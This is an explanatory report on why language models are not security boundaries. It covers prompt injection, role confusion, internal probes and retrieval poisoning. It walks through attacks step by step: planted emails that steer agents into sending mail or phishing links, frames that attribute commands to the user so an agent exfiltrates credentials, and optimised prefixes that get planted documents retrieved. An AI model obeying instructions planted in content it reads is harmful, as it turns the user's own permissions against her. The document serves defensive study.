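# Why a language model cannot serve as a security boundary, and how untrusted text steers it

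## What is a security boundary, and why is a language model not one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. Software around the model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a reply. The sequence at any moment is the model's context. The function has no side effects, so a model on its own cannot send or delete a message.

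An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools and run in a loop. The context lists the available operations, such as listing emails or sending them. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an operation and gives its arguments. Ordinary program code then carries out the operation and adds the output to the context as a tool result, and the model runs again on the longer context.

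Consider an assistant that reads a user's inbox and can send email on her behalf. She asks it to summarise her unread messages and draft replies to the urgent ones. By the time the model produces the summary, its context holds text from several hands:

| Part of the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions at the start of the context | The developer of the assistant |
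| Tool descriptions: what each tool does and how to call it | The developer, or the company that supplies the mail tool |
| The request | The user |
| Earlier output | The model, working from everything before it |
| Tool results: subject lines, message bodies, attachments | Whoever sent the emails |

The developer and the user have authority over the task. The senders do not, and anyone who knows the user's address can send a message. A calendar is no safer if outsiders can add invitations to it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which sets out formal conditions for a secure agent, excludes such a calendar from the trusted sources. Untrusted text is text that someone without authority over the task could have written or altered.

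Prompt injection is text that makes a model act on the wishes of someone who lacks the authority to instruct it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by a model that OpenAI had trained to look for ways of hijacking the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. This was OpenAI's test of its own product, and the company used the result to harden the agent. The attack didn't require guessing a password or finding a bug in the mail server, because the agent already had permission to send mail.

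### What a boundary has to do

A security boundary is a line that a system enforces regardless of what the party on the other side sends, so that crossing it requires permission. The classic account of what enforcement takes is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported an expert panel's findings on how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Until then, defence had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel worried about someone with a legitimate account who runs his own programs to subvert the system from inside. A person who emails the assistant is in a comparable position, because his text also enters the system by a legitimate route.

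The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind that program may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

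- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Without that, nobody can know that it works in all cases.

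Anderson applied these tests to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. For jobs such as input and output, however, the program called on the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not always apply. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was also open to tampering, as several successful penetration exercises had already shown.

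### The model in the monitor's place

Suppose the developer of the inbox assistant writes in the system prompt that the assistant must send mail only when the user has asked for it. The developer is then relying on the model to do the monitor's job. Li and colleagues argue that rules written in a prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria, and checking each criterion in turn supports their claim.

A security boundary must check every tool call. The model produces every call, but a prompt contains no check. A rule in the prompt is one sentence among perhaps thousands. It shifts the probabilities of the next token, but no step in the computation compares a proposed email with the rule and stops on a mismatch. Code outside the model can make that comparison. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls it complete mediation when the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through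 a monitor, which decides one request at a time. Code outside the model can also fail to provide complete mediation. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, access checks were built into individual tools, so a refusal by one tool did not apply to the others.

A language model does not meet the requirement to resist tampering, even though an email cannot change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model's output depends on both the weights and the context, and the attacker writes part of the context. The party the monitor should restrain therefore supplies some of the monitor's working state. Adding a second model as a guard does not solve this if the guard reads the same text. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reproduces an early case by Marco Buono, who asked a model to inspect a log for signs of injection. The log included a remark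 addressed to the inspector, and the model reported that no injection had taken place.

That leaves size. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which people first demonstrated these attacks, had 175 billion parameters. The count is not even the main difficulty, since each instruction in GCOS III had a defined meaning that a patient engineer could look up, and a single parameter has none. Developers therefore test models largely by attacking them. Anderson had already passed judgement on that method, which the "tiger teams" of the time used against operating systems. When a team fails to break in, all that anyone can state is that the security of the system is unknown. (No known team had yet failed.)

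Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every commercial system then on sale, and plenty of software in daily use would still fall short of his standard. Whether the failure can be repaired matters more. For operating systems, the panel proposed gathering the checks into a small kernel, so that the rest of the code could be large and faulty. Doing the same for the inbox assistant means taking the decision away from the model.

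### Why a prompt has no parameters

Engineers have met a close relative of this problem in databases, and there they solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A website that looks up a user might build its query by joining strings:

`"select * from users where username = '" + name + "'"`

An ordinary name returns that person's record. But the database receives a single string and uses the punctuation to determine where the name ends. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the database executes the command. In Willison's example, the command deletes the whole table of users.

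Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends `select * from users where username = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the name, so the command's structure is already fixed and the name is only a value to compare against. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C stresses that this works regardless of the input, because the database engine can never interpret the value as an instruction. The defence therefore doesn't depend on spotting suspicious values.

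Willison hoped language models would get the same kind of interface, with instructions in one parameter and data in others. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injection through the input still worked. Riley Goodside, whose experiments had prompted Willison's post, tried wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks in a strict data format, but another programmer soon bypassed that too. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

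The separate fields failed because the software joins their contents into one sequence for the model. The model has no parser that finishes processing the instructions before the data arrive. According to David C, the model internally has neither data nor instructions, only a "next token". Developers can mark each stretch of text with a role tag for its source and train a model to heed the tags, but the model uses the tags as input to the same prediction as the rest of the text.

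Another difference, which better engineering would not remove, is that the assistant has to understand an email to summarise it, whereas a database can look up a name without understanding it. Often the email should also change what the assistant does next. For example, if a colleague writes that the meeting has moved to four o'clock, the draft reply should say four o'clock. A developer cannot just make the model unaffected by what strangers write, because the user wants an assistant that responds to her mail.

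### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes an incident older than SQL injection, from his time at the computing company Tymshare. It involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

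The user had no permission to write to the billing file but could overwrite it through the compiler, which did. In Hardy's words the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company and the user, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to pass to the compiler.

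The inbox assistant is a deputy of this kind. It acts with the user's rights over her mailbox, and a sender without those rights can get the assistant to use them for him. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, apply the idea to the third-party apps that run inside ChatGPT, where the model chooses which app's tools to call and with what arguments. They showed that one app could leave text in the shared conversation that made the model pass altered details to another, benign app, so that it searched for hotels in the wrong city. They describe the context as a flat store that holds text from the user, the platform and every app, with no record of where the text came from.

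Hardy's remedy does not carry over neatly to language models. The compiler wrote statistics in one place in its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model mixes the wishes of the user and the sender before it makes any tool call, and a call that sends an email looks the same whoever's wishes led to it. David C therefore proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", arguing that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, whereas attacks on language models can only be made less likely and less damaging.

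The post states flatly that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. It qualifies the phrase "inherently confusable" with "I'd argue". Its forecast is more tentative still. It says it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. This forecast is an expert's reading of how present models work, and it leaves open whether another architecture might do better. OpenAI, which has strong commercial reasons to hope otherwise, reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved and that its nature makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging".

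### Where the term came from, and what it covers

Several people found the problem within a few months of each other in 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records a private report to OpenAI on 3 May, which Preamble made public in September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether one could do the equivalent of SQL injection to services built on GPT-3, and called it a "prompt-injection attack". The name spread only in September, when Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text containing an order to ignore the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned it in advance about such tricks. Willison, a software developer, proposed the name the next day, 12 September. He is often credited with it, but has since acknowledged that @himbodhisattva coined it first.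 On 16 September he published *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, in which he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious text into the application, and the harm usually falls on the developer. For example, a user might talk the inbox assistant into revealing its confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through content it retrieves, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and gave the first systematic account of it. The paper classifies the threats, which include data theft, fraud and manipulated content, and demonstrates attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications.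 These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible but give little evidence of how often they would succeed.

Greshake and colleagues also foresaw attacks through email. An assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send mail could leak that data on a stranger's instruction. It could also forward the malicious message to the user's contacts, spreading it like a computer worm. More generally, they compare processing untrusted data, once a model retrieves outside content, to executing arbitrary code. In these attacks the person harmed is the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

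Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the words interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, for example by coaxing a chatbot into writing what its maker trained it to refuse. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, instead class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. For the inbox, Willison's narrower usage is more helpful. A model that refused every dangerous request could still forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, because forwarding a document is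 an ordinary task when the user wants it done.

### Likelihood and permission

A model may lower the chance of a harmful act, but permission to act must not depend on its judgement. Developers still have good reason to train assistants to ignore malicious emails, because an assistant that ignores most of them is better than one that obeys them.

Even if each attack rarely works, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed. Suppose the assistant obeys one malicious email in a thousand. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 63 per cent for a thousand emails with *p* = 0.001. An attacker who learns from his failures should do better. With a parameterised query, sending more names to the database does not improve the attacker's chances.

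Companies trust employees who can be fooled, but a sensible company also limits what any one of them can do. It requires a second signature on a large payment, however convincing the email requesting it. OpenAI likens prompt injection to scams, and its goal is an agent that a user can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". That may be a reasonable goal for the model, but an agent that met it would still need limits of this kind. In August 2026, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

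A developer can test whether an assistant relies on its model as a security boundary by supposing that a hostile sender wrote every tool call, then checking which calls the rest of the system would carry out. If it would send the tax documents to any address in the call, only the model's interpretation of its context protects them, and the sender wrote part of that context.

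## Why does a model not keep instructions apart from data?

An inbox assistant can obey an email even when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model. They told the model to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, from a colleague, announced a team-building event and asked the reader to confirm by email. The model called the function that sends email and confirmed.

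Daniel had addressed his request to the user. The context contained enough text to work that out, including markers around the emails. Tracing his email through the software shows what happens to the information about who wrote it.

### From an email to a tool call

A model given only the line "What is 1+1?" might once have continued with another sum instead of an answer, so people wrote labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts. Developers later replaced these labels with role tags, which the software inserts automatically (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The paper considers five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply, and tool results. When the inbox assistant fetches Daniel's email, the software adds the email to the context between markers that open and close a tool result.

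The real markers are normally reserved tokens. Well-written software never produces a reserved token from the text of an email, so Daniel's email cannot end the tool result that contains it and begin a message from the user, though it could imitate the look of one. The label on his email is therefore usually correct, but the model receives that label as a few more tokens in the sequence.

The model then looks up each token in a table to turn it into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. It uses the same table for the whole context, so at this stage the vector for "send" holds no information about who wrote the word. The vector is the same in Daniel's email as in the user's request, which *ASIDE* (2025) gives as a reason for embedding data separately.

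The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention, the step in which tokens take up information from one another. For every token the layer uses learned weights to compute three further vectors, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight of token *j* in the new vector for token *i* is

*w*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub>·*k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m≤i</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub>·*k*<sub>m</sub> / √*d*)

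where *d* is the length of the query vector. The layer adds up the values *v*<sub>j</sub> in these proportions and uses the sum to update the vector for token *i*. It runs many such calculations side by side, then processes each token's vector separately.

Through attention, the vector for "send" can reflect the word's source, because it takes up information from the marker that opened the tool result. The same weighted sum also adds information from "please", "urgently" and whatever else the sender wrote nearby. Training can give the marker a strong effect, but the sender's words can offset it, and nothing guarantees the marker a minimum weight in the sum.

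The formula does enforce one rule, which is that no wording in a later token can alter an earlier vector. Designers mask out the tokens after position *i*, so the sum covers only those up to *i*. A similar mask could hide Daniel's email from everything that follows it, but the assistant would then be unable to summarise the email.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

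*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. The start of a call to the mail tool is one of many possible continuations. Its score depends on everything that attention has mixed in, including the email.

### Why removing the randomness does not help

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same email may hijack the assistant on one run and fail on the next. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined prompts for which the model followed an injected instruction in some samples and resisted it in others. The model resisted in 57 per cent of samples.

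Developers can set the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the token with the highest score. The same context then gives the same output, apart from small numerical differences between runs on some hardware. This is useful for testing, but the scores still depend on the email, so the sender has as much influence over the output as before.

Suppose one token decides whether an assistant obeys or resists an instruction in an email, and the token for resisting has a probability of 0.57. At temperature zero, the assistant resists that email every time. If the sender rewords the email and lowers that probability to 0.49, the assistant obeys every time, assuming obeying is the only alternative. An attacker with a copy of the same model can search for such a wording in private and then rely on it. A rule in ordinary code that allows mail only to addresses in the user's contacts is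 also repeatable, but its result doesn't depend on the email's wording.

### Measuring separation from the outside

Daniel's email is one case. To measure how often a model behaves this way, Zverev and colleagues treat it as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They take a short extra task *x* and place it first in the data and then in the instruction. The separation score is the average difference in the model's behaviour:

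sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

*D* is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the average is over many triples of instruction, data and task. If the software concatenated the two inputs, both arrangements would produce the same string and the score would be zero. A model that never carried out tasks in its data would score high.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly, since a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose extra tasks with a one-word answer that would be unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the model must judge the sentiment of a remark about a failed product launch, and the remark ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. A sentiment analysis is unlikely to contain the word "murder", so its appearance indicates that the model answered the question. The practical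 score counts only the cases in which the word appears when the extra task is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the task is in the data.

The researchers ran 9,160 such items on nine models from 2023 and 2024, putting the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Scores ranged from 13.3 per cent for Phi-3-mini to 73.2 per cent for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 per cent. The researchers suspected that smaller models scored better partly because they struggle to do two tasks at once. Gemma-2B answered only 36.7 per cent of the extra tasks even when they were in the instruction.

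A prompt that told the model to follow only the text in a marked task block raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 per cent. GPT-4 still carried out hundreds of tasks it should have ignored, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write much of the test. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of extra tasks they answered when they were supposed to, from 67.8 to 50.0 per cent.

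These figures are out of date, and they were imprecise even when new. Developers train models to obey users, so a user's message is a poor stand-in for data. *SecOPD* (2026), which reuses the test, points out that matching words can overstate obedience, since a model may quote an injected instruction without following it. The scores also don't show whether a model that carries out a task in its data mistook the task for an instruction from its user, or identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway.

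### Reading the role from inside the model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tried to settle this by looking at the vectors inside the model. They used a role probe, a simple classifier that takes a token's vector from a middle layer and estimates which role the model has assigned to that token.

In real conversations, text inside user tags also sounds like a user, so such a probe could learn the style instead of the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each passage in the tags of every role in turn. The words were identical in all versions, so only the tags could account for a difference in the vectors. They trained the probe only on the words between the tags and used filler text so that it could not infer the role from position. For each token, the probe returns a probability for every role. They call the probability of the user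 role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's replies scored 96 per cent on average as assistant text. They scored 92 per cent both without any tags and with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In the latter case, they scored only 1 per cent as user text. The probes had learned only from tags, so the model must represent text that is tagged as a reply and text that sounds like a reply in much the same way.

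The case that matters for the inbox is text that sounds like a user and arrives in a tool result. The researchers measured users' messages from 200 real conversations under both kinds of tag in four open-weight models, two from OpenAI, one from Nvidia (Nemotron) and one from Alibaba (Qwen).

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
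| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under tool tags stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, whereas it would have been close to zero if the tags alone had determined it. The tags did lower Userness in all four models, but style had a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

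A similar problem affects system prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, whether the probe read text as system text depended mainly on how early the text appeared. Untagged text at the very start of the context scored close to 100 per cent, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5 per cent. The test covered only one model, and the researchers warn that developers train for system prompts in very different ways.

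### Does role confusion predict hijacking?

The researchers then gave an agent a shell, a folder containing simulated credentials and the task of summarising a web page. Each page contained the same hidden command to send the credentials to an outside server, surrounded by one of 212 short frames. Some frames stated in plain words who had written the command, others imitated the chat formats of various models, and 30 were controls with no signal about the role. The researchers measured the Userness of the command alone, then recorded whether the agent sent the credentials.

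Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2 per cent in the lowest band to 70 per cent in the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness. Simply claiming that the user wrote the command moved its vectors towards those of genuine user text.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression that included the role each frame declared, to check whether frames that name the user are simply more persuasive, regardless of what the probe measures. Userness still predicted success (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30). With that coefficient, a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

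This is only partial evidence of causation. The experiment varied Userness by changing the words around the command, and those words may also have affected the agent in other ways. The regression controls for the declared role but not for other differences between the frames. The probes are linear, so they can find only information that lies along directions in the model's internal space. The probes covered four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, but all 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b.

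That model was unusually easy to hijack. In a separate test on 100 web pages, where the agent was warned about malicious code, plain injected commands succeeded 26 per cent of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 per cent against the others. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns, which would leave a model exposed to unfamiliar attacks. They also devised an attack using text that imitated a model's reasoning, which the model relied on as if it were its own. The attack's success shows that unfamiliar attacks can work, but it does not establish what the resistant models had memorised.

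### The case that models do separate the two

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, that models already separate instructions from data internally and that a defender can use this separation. On their account, a model's first training on huge amounts of text spreads factual content widely across its internal space, and later training to follow instructions draws commands together into a small region. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of text lie much further apart in the instruction-trained version than in the version without that training.

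Their detector, AEGIS, looks for the direction that best tells commands from other content:

*w* ∝ Σ<sub>I</sub><sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>I</sub> − μ<sub>K</sub>)

Here μ<sub>I</sub> and μ<sub>K</sub> are the average vectors for instructions and for factual content, and Σ<sub>I</sub> describes how instructions vary. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in phrasing, such as that between "summarise" and "give me the short version". AEGIS measures how far an input's vector lies along *w* in several layers, combines the results, and flags the input if the combined score exceeds a threshold set on harmless examples.

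On Qwen3-4B, AEGIS classified about 98.5 per cent of inputs correctly across eight kinds of attack and missed at most 0.21 per cent of the injections. The paper's prose gives the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged as 0.29 per cent, but its results table gives 0.0290, which is 2.9 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, in the default setting, AEGIS missed up to 3.9 per cent of attacks. The largest of the three models tested had 8 billion parameters. The tests used fixed sets of attacks, two of which also supplied examples for building the detector, and nobody tried to design an attack against AEGIS itself.

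Even taken at face value, these results are compatible with role confusion. AEGIS detects that a passage contains a command where there should only be content. But ordinary mail often contains commands, as Daniel's message did. To handle such mail properly, the assistant must also represent whose command it is, and Ye and colleagues found that imitation misleads models about this.

### Can a model hold a signal without acting on it?

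Even if the assistant has a clear internal record that Daniel's request is only material for a summary, that record protects the user only if it affects what the assistant does next. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) tested separately whether such a record exists and whether it affects the model's behavior.

The researchers began with pairs of prompts that contained the same command, such as to add two numbers. In one prompt the user asked the model to carry out the command, and in the other to summarise a note containing it. They scored a probe on how well it told the two apart, using AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, which reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role in the probe's training data, the probe scored 0.924 on a 7-billion-parameter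 Qwen model and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

Yu and colleagues ran a different test from Ye and colleagues, so their results need not conflict. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the user stated how to treat the command, and no text imitated another source. A model may follow such a statement well and still attribute a stranger's email to its user if the email sounds like the user.

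The researchers next tested whether changing the signal would change the model's behaviour. They ran the Qwen model on 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They took the component of the internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data, and copied it from one run into the other. In layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool. In layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82 to 98 per cent of pairs, while copying everything except that component changed it in only 4 to 7 per cent. The text's role as instruction or data was thus readable in layers where editing it had almost no effect on the choice. However, both requests in each pair were instructions, so the experiment shows that tool choice is sensitive to this direction, but not that role alone decides it.

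Other measurements also find that signs of an injection can be easiest to detect some way before the layers that determine whether the model complies. A probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* distinguished injected prompts from harmless ones with at least 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but intervening in roughly the first two-fifths of the layers had a negligible effect on compliance. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports that the measured gap between instruction text and user text in Llama 3.1 8B is widest at layer 8 and shrinks towards the output. Chen and colleagues likewise found that AEGIS missed more attacks in the deeper layers of Qwen3-4B.

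Russinovich (2026) tested the role-confusion account causally in *CounterSteer*. He looked for directions in the internal state that a defender could subtract from tool results to stop a model from following injections. Two candidate directions cleanly separated attacks from harmless text, but adjusting them did not change what the model did. The direction that distinguishes user text from tool text influenced obedience in gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the 1,000 hijacking attempts, but not in Qwen3-30B. This strengthens Ye and colleagues' explanation for gpt-oss-20b. Role probes have also given uneven results elsewhere. An exploratory adaptation in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) produced AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.82 on one Qwen and one Gemma model.

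So the answer varies with the model and the layer, and a developer cannot assume that a signal controls the model's behaviour just because a detector can read it. Code outside the model could use such a signal to block the next tool call whenever the detector flags something. But the detector would then be another guard that depends on the sender's text, and it would sometimes miss attacks and raise false alarms.

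Probes may find little sign of some attacks before the model starts writing. Russinovich examined cases in which the attacker leaves a legitimate tool call in place but supplies one of its arguments, such as the address for a reply the user did ask for. His probes could not detect the model's decision in the untrusted text or at the other points he checked before the model began to write. They detected it only as the model wrote the argument. A detector of this kind would therefore check too early if it cleared an email before the assistant started its reply.

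## How do messages, documents, web pages and emails steer a model?

Text from a stranger can change an assistant's answer, for example by making an inbox summary leave out an unpaid invoice. It can also make the assistant take an action the user never requested, such as forwarding a document, or change a value in an action the user did request, such as the address on a reply. The user might notice a stray message in the sent folder, but a wrong digit in an account number is much harder to spot, and a summary with something missing looks like any other summary.

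Four channels bring ordinary content into the context:

| Channel | Who can write to it | How the text enters the context | What the user sees of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | Anyone with access to the assistant | Directly, under the user's role tag | All of it, though she may have pasted parts unread |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit a file, or fill in a field of a record | A search picks passages that resemble the question | The answer, perhaps with a list of sources |
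| Emails and invitations | Anyone who knows the user's address | The user asks about her mail or calendar, or a search picks the message | The message as her mail program displays it, if she opens it |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone the site lets post there | The agent opens the page, or a search tool returns it | The page as a browser displays it, if she visits |

### User messages

The user of the inbox assistant has authority over her own mailbox, so the assistant should do what she asks with it. That authority doesn't extend to everything the software can reach. For example, a shop's support assistant may be able to look up every order. A customer may ask about his own parcel, but he has no right to other customers' addresses or to the confidential discount rules in the system prompt. His account is genuine and the software correctly tags his message as coming from the user,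 but the tag identifies the sender without establishing what information he is allowed to have.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) mentions that a hostile user might try to extract records from an application's database or push a chatbot into granting a discount.

If the shop's assistant queries the order database with the shop's own permissions, a customer can use the assistant to reach other people's records, much as the Tymshare user reached the billing file through the compiler. The only protection is a sentence in the system prompt. The system prompt is even more exposed than the database, because the whole prompt is in the context every time the model runs, and the model can repeat any part of it.

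A user's message can also contain someone else's words. For example, a user might paste in a letter from her landlord and ask what it means. The software tags the whole message as hers, so even a model that followed role tags perfectly would give the landlord's words the same authority as her own.

### Retrieved documents

Most organisations hold far more text than fits in a model's context, so they use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the text and passes only a few passages to the model. Anyone who can edit a shared file can add text to such a collection, and outsiders often fill in parts of its records. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a target user €0.02 and put instructions in the payment's description. When the user asked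 for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description along with them, and could then deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. Blue41, which ran the test, helps banks secure such assistants, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the danger.

The payment reached the model because the customer had asked for a list that included it. Planted text in a large collection first has to win a search. An embedding model *E* turns each text into a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The system compares the question *q* with each document *D* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

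sim(*q*, *D*) = *E*(*q*)·*E*(*D*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*D*)‖)

It then returns the few documents with the highest scores. When it returns five, the planted document is included only if no more than four legitimate documents score higher.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that most earlier tests skipped this step, for example by having the user ask about her latest email when that was the malicious one. They took 11 public collections, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, chose 100 questions for each, and planted a single document per question. A plain malicious instruction never ranked among the top five results. An order to give a fixed answer has little to do with a question about, say, travel expenses, so their vectors point in different directions.

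The researchers then put a short prefix in front of the instruction, solely to make the text more similar to the question. An automated search found the prefix by querying the embedding model, without access to its internals or to the other documents. In seven collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens put the planted document in the top five results almost every time. The harder collections needed around 15 tokens, and the success rate was typically above 80 per cent. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost about $0.21 per question.

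The attack's success depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best legitimate document had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. Questions that the collection covers well are therefore harder to hijack.

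Chang and colleagues tested what happens after a model retrieves a malicious email, using the published mailbox of an Enron employee. They wrote ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask, planted one malicious email for each, and ran every test five times. When OpenAI's GPT-4o worked as a single agent, a planted email made it send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 to 98 per cent of runs. A different email, meant to make it run code that stole login keys, worked in only 2 to 4 per cent. When several GPT-4o agents divided the work, the theft succeeded in 72 to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code treated a request from another agent as trustworthy and never received the email itself. But they had also rewritten the malicious text for the multi-agent test, so dividing the work may not explain the whole increase. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer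 models may well behave differently.

The attacker also has to guess the question and the embedding model. A prefix built on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family put the document in the top five only 10 per cent of the time when the target used an OpenAI embedding model. The study did not test systems that combine similarity with keyword search or re-rank the results, either of which might stop more attacks. Retrieval therefore protects well against carelessly planted text, but much less against an attacker who knows the system and the likely questions.

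### Emails and invitations

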